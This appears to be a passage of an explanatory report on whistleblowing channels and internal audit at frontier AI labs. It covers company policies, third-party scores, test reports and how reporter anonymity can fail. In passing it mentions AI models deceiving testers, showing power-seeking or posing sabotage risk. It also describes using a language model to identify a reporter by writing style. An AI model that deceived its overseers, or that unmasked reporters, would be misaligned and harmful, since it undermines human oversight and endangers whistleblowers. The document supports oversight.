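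OpenAI's rules on who can report are fairly broad. They cover employees, interns, agents and contractors, and they don't limit safety reports to "covered employees" under SB 53. But in a footnote, OpenAI tells outside staff to go to their own employer first, unless the matter is an emergency or involves OpenAI employees. A contractor who finds a flaw in a model while red-teaming might not know whether this applies to them, and an employment agency is poorly qualified to judge such a flaw.

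OpenAI defines good faith as a reasonable belief that misconduct may have occurred or that a safety concern needs more attention. It does not protect knowingly false reports. A tester who honestly misreads an evaluation score falls somewhere between the two, though it is easier to reasonably believe that a matter needs another look than that a catastrophe threatens.

Staff may report to outside authorities without telling the company, and OpenAI names the California Attorney General's hotline as one option. Only the appendix for the European Union protects staff who go to the press (under the conditions EU law sets), covers former employees, and promises not to disclose a whistleblower's identity without their consent unless the law requires it. Elsewhere, OpenAI still forbids current and former staff to reveal trade secrets, except in legally protected disclosures.

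### OpenAI's incident process and the Integrity Line

OpenAI runs its ordinary route under an AI Safety Incident Response Plan. According to its framework, the company may learn of an incident from automated monitoring, "employee escalation", users, regulators or the press. Staff then decide whether the event qualifies as an incident, judge its severity and notify the teams concerned. The framework doesn't mention the Integrity Line or explain how a report to Compliance gets into the incident plan. This omission also reduces OpenAI's exposure to SB 53's larger penalty if it neglects the line.

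On September 16, 2026, OpenAI added another process, set out in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, for tracking, investigating and disclosing cases in which a model behaves in ways its developers did not intend. The framework came with six reports from the previous six months. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes the process as a new way to report safety issues internally. Because it starts from a model's behaviour, it is closer to incident escalation than to a speak-up channel. But an engineer who sees a model deceive its testers can now report it in at least three places, and an auditor should check that a report to any one of them reaches the people who run the others.

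### Anthropic's channel for breaches of its own policy

Anthropic's published whistleblowing policy covers only suspected noncompliance with its Responsible Scaling Policy. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) dates the first publication to December 2025, and Anthropic updated the document in February 2026. The Future of Life Institute's scoring sheet cites a version dated March 24, 2026. Anthropic told the institute that a second, internal policy covers violations of law and of the company's other rules. It has not published that policy.

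Staff can report by email or anonymously. AIWI reports that the anonymous route runs on NAVEX, an outside vendor's tool. In an earlier version of the channel, reporters could use a non-company device and received a random password that let them log in later to add documents and exchange messages.

Reports at Anthropic go by default to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who also investigates them. In December 2025 this was Jared Kaplan, one of the company's founders. The policy provides other recipients when the officer should not handle a report, and in the version AIWI read, reports about the officer went to Anthropic's president. The board receives updates every quarter, and the company tests the hotline periodically.

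In the February update, Anthropic also created a way for staff to ask informally about a possible violation. These conversations aren't reports, so they may leave no case file. Staff probably benefit on balance, since someone who half-remembers a commitment can check it without accusing anybody. The risk is that an employee thinks she has reported a violation when the company has treated it as a question.

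OpenAI sends safety reports to Compliance, whose staff need experts to explain them. Anthropic sends them to the officer responsible for the commitments that someone may have broken. He will understand a report at once, but he may have taken part in the decision it criticises.

The scope of Anthropic's published channel also depends on what the company has promised. The institute criticises version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy for walking back earlier commitments to pause development. An employee who thinks Anthropic should have paused has no noncompliance to report if the policy no longer required a pause. The right-to-warn signatories had the same problem with whistleblower law. Anthropic did tell the institute that its channel covers credible safety concerns that violate no specific policy. If so, the wording is probably in the document that outsiders can't read.

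A reporting policy can also fall behind the safety policy it refers to. Anthropic aligned the February update of its reporting policy with version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which had reached version 3.4 by July 8. An auditor should check that the reporting policy is up to date and that investigators judge each report against the version in force when the events happened.

### Companies without a published policy

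Google DeepMind has no public policy of its own on raising concerns. Google's code of conduct lists ways to raise them, forbids retaliation, and covers outside staff as well as employees. Most of what the Future of Life Institute knows beyond that comes from Google DeepMind's survey answers, and in 2026 the company replied only that nothing had changed since the previous year.

Meta makes its Whistleblower and Complaint Policy available to staff and summarises it in a public code of conduct. It told the institute that it was developing a further procedure for confidential and anonymous reports about AI. Staff could use it to report that the company has broken its Advanced AI Scaling Framework, or that its work poses a "specific and substantial danger" to the public, a phrase that matches SB 53. As Meta describes it, every such report would ultimately go to the internal governance function,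 the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk, even if the report was about the Chief AI Officer. Meta was still writing this procedure in the first half of 2026, by which time it was already late if Meta counts as a large frontier developer.

xAI has stated that its employees can raise imminent threats to public safety with government agencies. It gave the institute more detail about its internal arrangements in a 2025 survey, but did not return the 2026 one.

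Mistral, a French company, refers to a formal whistleblower policy and an anonymous channel "for users to report potential issues or fraud concerns", but "users" may not include staff. EU law requires all but small employers to run an internal channel, so the lack of a public document is weak evidence that Mistral has no such channel.

Alibaba's code of ethics tells employees to report violations of the law, the code and related company policies to a compliance officer, and promises no retaliation. The institute found nothing public from DeepSeek or Z.ai, and Z.ai skipped the whistleblowing part of the survey.

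### The Future of Life Institute's scores

The institute scored each company from 0 to 10 on 29 sub-indicators in five areas: reporting channels, protection from retaliation, investigation, governance of the system, and AI-specific provisions. It drew most of the sub-indicators from an international standard for whistleblowing systems (ISO 37002), guidelines from the International Chamber of Commerce, and the EU directive.

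| Company | Average mark | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5.7 | Published policy on its scaling commitments |
| Google | 5.6 | Survey answers |
| OpenAI | 5.4 | Published policy |
| Meta | 4.7 | Harassment policy and survey answers |
| xAI | 1.0 | 2025 survey answers |
| Alibaba | 0.5 | Code of ethics |
| Mistral | 0.5 | A statement on its website |
| DeepSeek | 0.0 | None found |
| Z.ai | 0.0 | None found |

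All nine companies scored zero on five sub-indicators. Two cover whether anyone measures or checks the channel, through effectiveness metrics (such as how long investigations take and how many reporters suffer retaliation) and regular independent audit and certification. The other three cover rules for keeping and deleting data, a secure documentation system, and monitoring for retaliation for at least 12 months after a case closes.

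The institute gives zero wherever it has no information, so a zero can mean that a company does nothing or that it publishes nothing. Anthropic and DeepSeek both score zero on certification, though Anthropic offers more. AIWI quotes Anthropic's commitment to "ongoing monitoring, and both internal and external reviews" of its reporting policy, and the company also tests its hotline. Neither measure is certification, and Anthropic has not published any results.

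OpenAI's marks are the easiest to check because its whole policy is public. Five of them fit the text badly.

| Sub-indicator | Mark | What OpenAI's policy provides |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous two-way reporting | 0 | Compliance can correspond with an anonymous reporter through the Integrity Line |
| Protection for taking AI risks to outside bodies | 0 | Protection for good-faith reports to any authorised government body, including on catastrophic safety issues |
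| Acknowledgement within seven days | 10 | Two business days, but only for misconduct |
| Feedback within three months | 10 | 30 days, but only for misconduct |
| Separate channel for reports about senior executives | 10 | None, though the company may tell the Audit Committee about serious allegations |

The first zero is wrong. The second is too harsh, even if OpenAI doesn't extend the protection to independent safety organisations outside government. The three high marks have some basis. For instance, OpenAI told the institute that staff can report to a board member or committee, but its policy lists neither as a place to report. The two deadlines don't apply to safety concerns.

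Changing the first two marks to 10 and the last three to zero gives an average of 5.1, close to the published 5.4, because the errors happen to nearly cancel out. But the corrected marks would give an engineer quite a different picture of OpenAI's channel. She can write anonymously and get an answer, but she has no date by which to expect it.

The institute seems to average the marks within each area and then average the five results. This method reproduces its figures for Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba, but not for Google, xAI or Mistral. Google's printed marks give 5.8, which would put it first, so the order of the top three isn't informative.

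Meta's marks for AI provisions should also be given less weight. It got 10 for protecting reports that it has broken its safety framework, although the procedure for making those reports was unfinished. The institute counts survey answers as evidence, and much of Google's and Meta's standing is based on descriptions of documents that no outsider can read. OpenAI and Anthropic publish theirs, which opens them to closer criticism.

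### AIWI's assessment and its campaign for publication

AIWI reviewed OpenAI's three-page 2024 policy with legal and academic experts, sent the company 13 recommendations, and then compared them with the 13-page replacement. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) finds that the new policy significantly or partly meets eight of the 13, including three of the five that AIWI had called critical. OpenAI told AIWI that it had begun the revision before the recommendations arrived, so it isn't clear how much they influenced the new policy.

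The three critical improvements were giving Compliance a central role in place of heavy involvement by the legal team, creating a separate category for AI safety concerns, and setting deadlines for contacting people who file reports. AIWI doesn't mention that OpenAI's deadlines apply to misconduct reports but not to AI safety concerns.

AIWI also lists four commitments that California law calls for and that OpenAI's policy omits:

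- monthly updates to the reporter
- quarterly reports to officers and directors
- an annual notice of rights to staff
- a separate route for misconduct by senior leaders

SB 53 plainly requires the first two, and their absence matters. The third is looser than AIWI suggests, since the annual notice is only one of two permitted methods. The fourth goes beyond the statute. SB 53 also doesn't require a company to write any of the four into its speak-up policy. As AIWI acknowledges, OpenAI may send monthly updates without having promised them, but then the reporter won't know to complain when one doesn't arrive.

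AIWI's remaining criticisms apply anywhere. OpenAI offers no appeal to a reporter who disagrees with the outcome, and no direct route to the Safety and Security Committee. It doesn't explain how independent Compliance is of Legal, HR and the executives, and it publishes no measures of how the channel performs. It gives no assurance that its lawyers won't claim legal privilege over discussions of a report, which could keep them out of evidence if the reporter later sues for retaliation.

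These reviews are part of Publish Your Policies, a campaign AIWI launched in July 2025 with more than 35 signatories, including former AI company staff, lawyers and academics. By December 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic had published their policies, but the other four companies the campaign tracked (Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Mistral) had not. OpenAI first published its policy in October 2024, after a public row over its non-disclosure agreements, while Anthropic published without a scandal of that kind.

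AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, told Transformer for its article *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* that an AI company had responded to the campaign with a cease-and-desist letter. He declined to name the company because he was still trying to work with it. Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company, did not answer Transformer's questions about publishing their policies.

AIWI calls publishing the policy Level 1 transparency. Level 2 means publishing how many reports arrive, how many are anonymous, how often reporters suffer retaliation and how satisfied they are. Microsoft, Volkswagen and Siemens publish annual whistleblowing statistics, according to the Future of Life Institute. AIWI thinks Anthropic could be the first AI company to reach Level 2, because it has committed to monitoring and has shared some usage information informally in a review with METR.

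### What a written policy can and cannot show

A published policy is useful mainly because it commits the company to something specific. OpenAI commits to acknowledging a misconduct report within two business days, and an auditor can check the dates. A breach of a vaguer policy is harder to prove. The policy also shows what an employee can know in advance when she decides whether to report. If it sets no deadline for safety concerns, she won't count on a quick answer, even if the compliance team answers them all within a day.

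Reading a policy closely can also reveal design faults before anyone has used it. For example, a reader can see without case files that Meta's planned procedure sends every report to the Chief AI Officer, and that one event can fit both of OpenAI's tracks.

But companies can break their own rules. Alibaba's code promised no retaliation, but in 2021 the company dismissed an employee who had publicly accused her manager of sexual assault after her internal complaints had no result. Alibaba said she had spread false information. The institute gives Meta full marks for its list of forbidden forms of retaliation, yet Meta has enforced a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director who wrote a critical memoir. She faces a $50,000 penalty for each breach. Neither case is about AI safety, but both show why the institute keeps a separate indicator for track record.

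A promise in a policy may not be a legal right. AIWI warns that most American technology companies employ staff "at will", meaning that they can dismiss them without giving a reason, and that this usually outweighs what a policy promises. It also points to the Dodd-Frank Act, the main federal law for financial whistleblowers. Since the US Supreme Court's *Digital Realty* decision, the Act's anti-retaliation rules don't protect someone who reports a securities violation inside the company unless they also report it to the Securities and Exchange Commission.

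Finally, outsiders can't tell from a policy whether the company follows it. The Future of Life Institute and AIWI both work from documents and from what companies tell them, so neither can find out whether OpenAI's Compliance team answers safety reports as quickly as misconduct reports. An internal auditor could check this by comparing the dates in the case management system.

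## Who audits the channel and how independent they are

The board can rely on that comparison only if the person who makes it had no part in handling the reports. But in many companies, internal audit runs the hotline or investigates the cases.

### What an audit engagement is

Internal auditors who follow the profession's rules work to the IIA's *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024), in force since January 2025. Each audit assignment, called an engagement, has its own objective and scope. The auditors choose criteria, which describe how the activity should work, and collect evidence of the condition, the IIA's term for how it does work. A gap between the criteria and the condition is a potential finding. The auditors look for its root cause with management, judge how much it matters, and report to the board and senior management.

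Suppose auditors look into what became of the engineer's report about the two weeks of missing records.

| Part of the engagement | What the auditors might write |
|---|---|
| Objective | Establish whether safety concerns reach the committee that can halt tests, in time and with their substance intact |
| Criterion | The committee sees the reporter's own description before it next decides on the tests |
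| Condition | The committee's papers contain one line: "logging issue, resolved" |
| Root cause | The template for those papers allows one line per item |
| Effect | The committee approved more tests without knowing that nobody could say what the model had done |
| Recommendation | Attach the original report to the committee's papers |

The case management system might show the case as closed on time, so auditors also need the committee's papers to support this finding. The IIA treats evidence as more reliable if auditors obtain it themselves or from an independent source, so a document in the committee's files is stronger evidence than a compliance officer's memory of sending it. Evidence is sufficient if another competent person could repeat the work and reach the same conclusion. If auditors can't get the evidence they need, they must decide whether to report that as a finding. When managers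 dispute a result, auditors have to discuss it with them but don't have to change it.

Whether people speak up also depends on how managers behave, and the IIA has tried to make that easier to audit. Its *Organizational Behavior Topical Requirement* (2025), which takes effect on December 15, 2026, sets a baseline for assessing a company's controls over behaviour. According to the IIA newsletter *Tone at the Top* (2025), auditors should use the requirement in reviews of culture and in any other engagement where behaviour affects the outcome. That includes audits of speak-up channels. Under the IIA's *Organizational Behavior User Guide* (2025), auditors who leave out any part of the requirement must record their reason in writing.

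The profession also has guidance on ethics programmes, which covers reporting and escalation. IIA Netherlands' *The IIA Releases New Global Practice Guide on Evaluating Ethics Programs* says that internal audit plans must consider covering these programmes. A chief audit executive (the head of internal audit) can therefore leave the hotline out of this year's plan, but only after considering it.

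### Where the criteria come from

The IIA requires auditors to first judge whether the board and senior management have set adequate criteria. If the criteria are adequate, auditors must use them; if not, they identify better ones in discussion with the board and management. At OpenAI, for example, an auditor could propose that the two-day target for acknowledging misconduct reports also apply to AI safety concerns. The company would find this hard to refuse because it set the target itself.

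Auditors can take some criteria from laws such as SB 53 and more from outside frameworks. ISO 37002:2021, the international standard that the Future of Life Institute drew on for its scores, divides the work into receiving a report, assessing it, addressing it and concluding the case. It is based on the principles of trust, impartiality and protection. An auditor can use it to spot missing procedures. But ISO 37002 gives guidelines, not requirements, so an auditor who reports a departure from it still has to explain why the departure matters.

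Transparency International, the anti-corruption organisation, has an assessment framework for internal whistleblowing systems that gives more weight to the person who reports. It is a good source of questions about who may use the channel, what protection they get and whether anyone keeps them informed. An organisation can use the framework to assess itself, which is cheap, but people tend to rate their own work generously.

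The US Justice Department's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* lists questions for prosecutors deciding how to treat a company under criminal investigation. Prosecutors ask whether the company's compliance programme is well designed, has the resources and authority to function, and works in practice. On hotlines, they ask whether employees know about the reporting mechanism and feel comfortable using it, and whether the company tests it, for example by following a report from start to finish. An auditor who wants to run that test can tell a reluctant manager that a prosecutor might one day ask about it. Debevoise notes that the department has added questions about AI, but these concern how a company uses and controls AI rather than whether staff can report a dangerous model.

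All of these frameworks are mainly about wrongdoing. They are less useful for assessing a concern about a model that breaks no rule, or for checking whether a committee heard the concern before a launch. The auditor has to write criteria for these cases and get the board to agree to them before the work starts. Otherwise managers can reject a finding by saying nobody told them about the standard.

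### When internal audit runs the hotline

*Building a Best-in-Class Whistleblower Hotline Program* reports a survey of members of the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) and the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), which received 1,600 responses in December 2022 and January 2023. Three quarters of the respondents' organisations had a hotline programme. Internal audit oversaw 42% of these programmes, alone or with others, more than any other department did. Only 39% of the programmes underwent formal audits. The *Research report* from the Chartered IIA, the profession's body in the UK and Ireland, found that nearly 60% of heads of internal audit act as a channel for whistleblowing.

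Companies have a sensible reason to let internal audit handle reports. It does not answer to the executives whom a report might accuse, so staff may trust it more than human resources. But an auditor who treated an engineer's report as a quarrel with her manager and sent it to human resources can't give the board an impartial opinion on whether triage works. Even an honest auditor has this problem, because people remember the reasons for their decisions and usually still find them good. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) calls this self-review bias.

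One American internal auditor in the ACFE and IIA survey approvingly described a working group of human resources, security, legal, compliance and internal audit that assigns investigations and reviews the results. That group probably makes better decisions than any one department would, but it leaves no department in the company that could audit those decisions independently.

The Chartered IIA's *Position paper* concludes that internal audit should either assure the board that the whistleblowing arrangements work or take part in running them. *IA's role in whistleblowing*, from the accountancy body ACCA, agrees that it "cannot do both". But the Chartered IIA also wants auditors who only give assurance to hear about every report and to reserve the right to investigate, which blurs the division. Seeing every report does little harm and helps auditors notice patterns. But if an auditor investigates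 a case, someone else should review that case when the channel is audited.

The global IIA has more permissive and more precise rules. It presumes that an auditor's objectivity is impaired for any activity the auditor was responsible for in the previous 12 months. If the chief audit executive is responsible for the hotline, an independent party outside the internal audit function must oversee any audit of it. If that responsibility is ongoing, the company must record it in the internal audit charter and get assurance another way, such as from a competent outside provider that reports independently to the board.

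### The remedies and their weaknesses

The cheapest remedy is to have a separate team, made up of people who have never handled a case, audit the hotline their colleagues run. This satisfies the 12-month rule for the individual auditors. But they still work for the person responsible for the hotline, and in an internal audit department of four, everyone may have handled a case.

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) compares in-house, outsourced and mixed arrangements. Outside firms bring established methods and look more independent, but they know less about how the company works and need to see sensitive material. They may also sell consultancy to the same client, a conflict of interest that has long worried banking regulators. For a speak-up channel, the company should also check that the reviewer doesn't operate the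 hotline. Who commissions the review matters even more, because if the head of compliance hires the firm and sets the scope, the review may cover the telephone line and leave out what happened to the reports.

Gomez and colleagues think a lab keeps the most flexibility with an in-house chief audit executive who brings in outside specialists. This is a good general arrangement, but it doesn't help if the executive also runs the hotline.

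The board's audit committee can instead hire an external assessor who reports directly to it. This gives the most independence from management, but not necessarily from the committee, which may be commissioning a review of its own oversight. In the ACFE and IIA survey, audit committees had a role in overseeing 36% of hotline programmes. The assessor also leaves when the report is finished, so someone inside the company has to check that it acts on the findings.

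A company can avoid most of these difficulties by giving the hotline to compliance, as OpenAI does, and limiting internal audit to assurance. But a Canadian fraud examiner told the ACFE and IIA that a compliance officer who reports to the chief executive often decides whether a complaint has merit, and can dismiss it without the board knowing it existed. An internal auditor with no part in running the hotline is well placed to catch such dismissals. A lab that is still setting up its audit function should probably choose this arrangement, because undoing a conflict later takes at least a year under the 12-month rule.

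### What is known about internal audit at AI labs

Jonas Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, argued for internal audit in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*. Non-executive directors work part-time and depend on what executives choose to tell them. A chief risk officer can tell them how large the risks are, and a chief audit executive can tell them how reliable that assessment is. When Schuett wrote the paper, none of the leading developers seemed to have an internal audit function, though he relied on public information and acknowledged that they might use different terms.

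Schuett also suggested that internal audit could be a contact point for whistleblowers. In his example, an engineer becomes convinced that a model shows early signs of seeking power, and a research lead who wants to release it threatens to fire her. Internal audit would be independent of the research lead and could take the matter to the board, and sensitive information would not have to leave the company. He acknowledges that this is not a typical role for internal audit. The idea is appealing, but a lab that adopted it could no longer use the same team to check how it handles whistleblowers.

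By December 2025, the public evidence had changed only a little. Gomez and colleagues describe labs that hold security certificates and hire outside groups, such as METR and Apollo Research, to evaluate particular models, but they found little evidence of assurance over company-wide governance or over compliance with the labs' own safety frameworks. Stelling and colleagues gave seven zeros for internal audit involvement, which is consistent with that finding. Both studies rely on what companies disclose, however, and a private company need not announce that it has appointed a chief audit executive.

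The parent groups of Google and Meta presumably have internal audit, which Gomez and colleagues call standard at publicly listed companies. Their auditors may not look at AI safety, though. Schuett notes that the profession has traditionally concentrated on finance, and an auditor whose job is to test payment approvals may never open a safety case. A job advertisement or company filing that mentions internal audit would therefore be weak evidence that the auditors cover safety. It would be more useful to know whether the chief audit executive reports to the board and whether the audit plan includes the speak-up channel.

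According to Gomez and colleagues, labs that signed the EU's Code of Practice must decide who is responsible for assessing whether their management of systemic risks is adequate, and must have the results reported to the board or an equivalent body. They can choose how to do this. Anthropic has separately promised to test its hotline and to have internal and external reviews of its reporting policy, so someone there should be doing part of an auditor's work.

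### Getting at the files

The IIA expects auditors to have unrestricted access to the records and people they need. This conflicts with a company's promise to people who use its speak-up channel that only a few people with a need to know will see their information. The company can meet both commitments if it counts one or two named auditors among those few and tells staff so before anyone reports. Adding auditors later would break the promise made to people who have already reported.

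The auditors can work inside the case management system without copying files, and refer to cases by number in their notes. Someone has to keep the list that matches the numbers to the cases so that another competent person can repeat the audit. The chief audit executive is the obvious choice, unless that person is also responsible for the hotline.

Some companies may offer auditors redacted files instead of full ones. *The problem with whistleblowing*, from the chartered accountants' institute ICAEW, describes how redactions and narrow investigations leave the underlying issues unresolved while the argument turns into an employment dispute with the whistleblower. If compliance redacts the files, the people under audit decide what the auditors see. It would be better to let the auditors choose a few files and read them in full.

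Outside assessors are harder to accommodate. METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk, which Gomez and colleagues discuss, offers one model. Anthropic gave METR written answers, interviews and responses to a checklist, and METR assessed where the evidence was strong and where it was limited. Similarly, an in-house auditor could read the case files and answer an outsider's questions, though the outsider would still have to trust the answers.

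Legal privilege, which can keep a company's discussions with its lawyers out of evidence, may block even an in-house auditor. Debevoise suggests involving outside counsel in whistleblower complaints partly because this may strengthen privilege over the investigation. That is sound advice for a company that fears a lawsuit, but it may make the most serious cases the hardest to audit. Showing privileged papers to an outsider can also forfeit the protection, so an external assessor will probably be refused access more often than an in-house auditor.

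Auditors usually need the original report, the dates, the names of those who received it and the decision that followed, not the legal advice. Privilege generally protects what people told their lawyers rather than the facts themselves, so a company can keep the advice in a separate file from the start. If lawyers still refuse access and management won't resolve the restriction, the IIA's rules require the chief audit executive to take it to the board. The audit report should also state that its conclusion covers only the safety reports the auditors could examine, for example four of the year's six if the lawyers hold back two.

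### Judging a technical concern

An internal auditor with a finance background can check that someone acknowledged a report on time, but may not notice that a summary leaves out the important part. "Logging issue, resolved" looks like a fair description of missing records to a reader who doesn't know what the records were for. Gomez and colleagues warn that governance audits can become disconnected from technical reality. They cite Equifax, the credit-reporting company, which had documented policies for handling incidents before its 2017 data breach but had failed to fix known vulnerabilities.

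Few people know both auditing and AI. A lab could move researchers into internal audit, but the IIA's 12-month rule would at first bar them from reviewing any controls they had recently helped design. Because the field is small, they may also have to judge their friends. An outside specialist would not have helped design the controls and may not have friends among the people being audited.

Investigators have to decide whether the model is dangerous. Auditors have the narrower task of establishing whether someone competent, with no stake in the answer, made that decision and understood what the reporter meant. A specialist could do much of this in a few days by comparing the original report with the paper that reached the committee. This doesn't require the model's weights or the reporter's name, so the security objections to outside auditors, which are serious for tests of the models themselves,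 are weaker here.

### The audit committee or the safety committee

Internal audit typically reports to the audit committee, and hotlines often do too. US law requires the audit committee of a listed company to set up procedures for receiving complaints about accounting, including anonymous ones from employees. Some labs also have a board safety committee, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee.

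An audit committee controls the auditors' mandate and can protect them from managers who dislike a finding. But its members may see a one-line summary of a safety concern as a paperwork fault, while members of a safety committee are more likely to ask what was missing and which release it affected. When a company has more than one governing body, the IIA defines "the board" as the one that gives internal audit its authority, so the formal report will normally go to the audit committee. The safety committee should receive every finding about a safety concern at the same time as the audit committee.

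A finding about the safety committee itself, for example that its chair received a concern and did nothing, should instead go to the audit committee or the full board. The IIA similarly advises the chief audit executive to take ethical concerns about the chairman of the board to all the directors.

Auditors may also find a concern that can't wait for the end-of-quarter report, such as an unanswered warning about a model due for release the following week. The IIA expects the board and the chief audit executive to agree in advance on which issues should go straight to the directors and by what process. At an AI lab, that list should include unanswered warnings about imminent releases and name the director to call.

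## Testing whether staff can reach the channel anonymously

An auditor can't learn from case files about a dead link or a login page that turned people away. The simplest way to find such faults is to use the channel. Eugene Soltes did this at nearly 250 American companies in *Paper Versus Practice* (2020), and an earlier version of the article, *The Difficulty of Being Good* (2018), describes the practical problems in detail. An auditor can do the same inside one company by submitting a test report, which is a fictitious report that someone with authority has approved in advance.

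### Running a test report

Very few people should know about the test beforehand. The chair of the audit committee can approve it in writing, and the chief audit executive and one lawyer can keep copies. The head of compliance should not know, because compliance is being tested. The tester also needs the written approval to protect herself, since companies such as OpenAI treat knowingly false reports as bad faith. The approval should name someone who will end the test before anyone halts a training run, accuses a colleague or notifies a state authority.

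The scenario has to look real. Compliance officers told Soltes that his first drafts were too precise and well formatted, so he made them more casual. He also worded them as questions about things that might happen, partly because his university's lawyers worried about liability if a company spent money investigating a false claim. A lab's auditor could write: "Suppose a team ran its safety tests on an older version of a model than the one it plans to release. Does anyone need to repeat them?" Staff can answer that question without searching for a culprit. They could look up an invented project name and find that it's fake, so the scenario should involve something real that many people use, without pointing to a real person.

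The tester then submits the same facts by phone and by web form, some weeks apart, using only the instructions that staff have. The tester should stay on the phone until the call is complete. Soltes stopped using the phone for his inquiries because call-takers varied so much in how well they wrote things down. One company's line cut him off after 11 minutes and again after 13, both times while the call-taker was looking for the PIN he would need to follow up. He couldn't tell whether this was a coincidence. An auditor who tests only the web form would miss these serious faults.

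The tester keeps a dated record of each page she has to click through, any request for her name, the wording the call-taker reads back, and every reply. Two weeks was long enough for Soltes, but in California the tester should wait at least a month to see whether the first monthly update arrives.

Finally, the auditor tells everyone who worked on the case that it was a test, and compliance marks the file so that directors don't count it as a real concern.

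### The costs of testing

Test reports take up investigators' time. If a lab receives six real safety reports a year, two tests would make up a quarter of the caseload. Test reports also deceive colleagues, which can damage trust. Compliance staff may suspect that the next alarming report is another test and give it less attention, and other employees who hear about fictitious reports may conclude that the channel is a trap.

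The company can reduce both risks by announcing that auditors occasionally test the channel, and that compliance must treat every report as real until told otherwise. It should also promise never to use a test to find out which employees would report a colleague. Much of the testing needs no deception. The auditor can check links, phone numbers and the vendor's logs with compliance's knowledge, using a report marked as a test, and use unannounced reports only to test how quickly and how well people respond.

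A few tests are good at finding constant faults, such as a disconnected number, but they can't measure how often reports get lost, and neither can a few real reports.

### What Soltes found

Soltes drew a random sample of 250 from 685 large and medium-sized listed companies. He called their phone lines, followed their web links and, over two months, sent companies up to four inquiries through web forms or email. The inquiries concerned:

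- a city council member who wanted to use the company's parking lot for his child's school
- a possible plan to hold back invoices
- a photograph of a colleague at a neo-Nazi rally
- a manager who gave a client's account to staff who drank with the client

Soltes met at least one obstacle to reporting at 49 companies, or 20% of the sample. Of the 53 obstacles he counted, 43 were on the web, five in email and five on the phone. The most common, with 20 cases, was a link to a hotline vendor's general page instead of the company's own form, and another 13 were incomplete or non-functioning websites. He could not test 19 more companies, in some cases because staff had to log in to the company intranet to find the contact details, so he considers 20% a conservative estimate.

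Companies did better once a report arrived. They closed or ignored 64 of 638 inquiries, about 10%, and first replies took less than five days on average. Even so, two companies sent the question about invoices to human resources.

Nobody appears to have repeated the study, and it has limits as evidence about AI labs. Soltes did the fieldwork in 2017, asked about ordinary misconduct and chose companies large enough to have compliance departments. He also used public contact details, which may have been older than those given to staff. But his suggestion that hotlines work at first and then deteriorate probably applies anywhere. Checking every number and link once a month takes a few minutes, and a lab has no good reason to skip it.

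Soltes also found that 13% of the companies discouraged anonymous reports, usually by urging people to give their names. Companies with more recent regulatory violations were more likely to do this. Some supposedly anonymous channels could reveal who was reporting. At one company, the employee who answered told him he had the wrong number, then used caller ID to call him back and offer to take his report. Another company's anonymous mailbox accepted messages only from company email accounts.

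### How anonymity fails

Suppose the engineer who found two weeks of missing records opens the web form on her work laptop. If the link is on an intranet page, she has already signed in. Many companies use single sign-on, where one login opens every internal system and leaves a record in each. If the form is behind that login, the system has her name before she types anything.

Even a form on an outside website can expose the person who uses it. Security software on an employee's work laptop may record the sites she visits or take screenshots. The office network can also record that her laptop connected to the hotline vendor at 2:07 p.m. for 11 minutes, even though encryption hides what she wrote. If the case management system shows a new report at 2:18 p.m., anyone who can see both records can guess who sent it.

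OpenAI's promise about metadata covers only the Integrity Line, and the policy doesn't mention work laptops or the office network. The policy also contains an internal short link, of a kind that usually works only on a company's own network and may record who clicks it. Staff are safest typing the public address into a personal phone and using mobile data rather than office Wi-Fi. A company that is serious about its promise should print this advice next to the link.

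Writing style can also give a reporter away. Many colleagues would recognise a favourite phrase, and at an AI lab someone with access to internal messages could use a language model to find which employee writes most like the report. The reporter could have a model rewrite her text, but not one that logs her prompts at work. If she reports by phone, the call-taker writes the report, which hides her style but may lose some of her meaning.

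Technology can't keep a reporter anonymous if only three people know about the missing records. The investigator has to hide the fact that anyone complained, for example by requesting the same records from several teams as part of a routine check. For a sample of cases, the auditor can count how many people could have known the reported facts and check whether the investigator asked the reporter, through the anonymous mailbox, before sharing details that narrowed down who the reporter could be.

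### What "verifiably anonymous" would need

The right-to-warn signatories wanted a "verifiably anonymous" process. Such a process needs mostly ordinary technology, and an auditor can check it at the vendor with a marked test report.

| What the channel needs | How to check it |
|---|---|
| No login that identifies the reporter | Open the form on a personal phone with no company account |
| No record of where the connection came from | Ask the vendor for everything it holds on the test report, including server logs and backups |
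| No record of the caller's number | Call from a known number, then inspect the call records and the phone bill |
| A mailbox that needs no email address | Log in with the case number and exchange messages |
| No hidden details in attachments | Upload a document with an author's name in its properties and look at the investigator's copy |
| No unmasking on request | Read the contract, then have an executive who knows about the test ask the vendor who sent the report |

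The phone bill matters because the owner of a toll-free number can often see a caller's number even if the caller has blocked it.

To test the company's own network, the auditor can send marked test reports from a work laptop in the office, a work laptop at home, a personal phone on office Wi-Fi and a personal phone on mobile data. She then gives a security engineer the time of each report and asks him to find the sender. If he identifies three of the four, staff need to know which route is safe. Nobody should run this exercise on a real report.

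The obvious fix is to stop logging connections to the vendor, but a lab's security team may object because an unmonitored site that accepts files is a convenient way to steal secrets. Limiting attachment size would block model weights, which are very large, but not a page of valuable code. Advising staff to use their own phones is easier and leaves the monitoring in place.

These checks give the auditor confidence in the channel's anonymity, but staff need evidence of it too. The company could publish the scope and results of an outside security firm's tests and have the tests repeated after each software change. It could also use a system whose code anyone can inspect, such as SecureDrop, which newsrooms use to receive leaks. Sources reach SecureDrop over Tor, a network that hides where a connection comes from.

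If a reporting form is open to the whole internet, the company can't verify that a report comes from an employee. A cryptographic method called a blind signature solves this by letting the company sign a digital token for each employee without seeing the token's contents. When someone later submits a report with a token, the company can recognise its own signature but can't match the token to a person. The company has to issue tokens to every employee automatically, because a list of people who asked for one would narrow down who sent a report. Most labs probably don't need this, since triage staff can usually judge whether a report comes from an insider, but it does show that the signatories' demand was technically possible.

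### The Barclays letters

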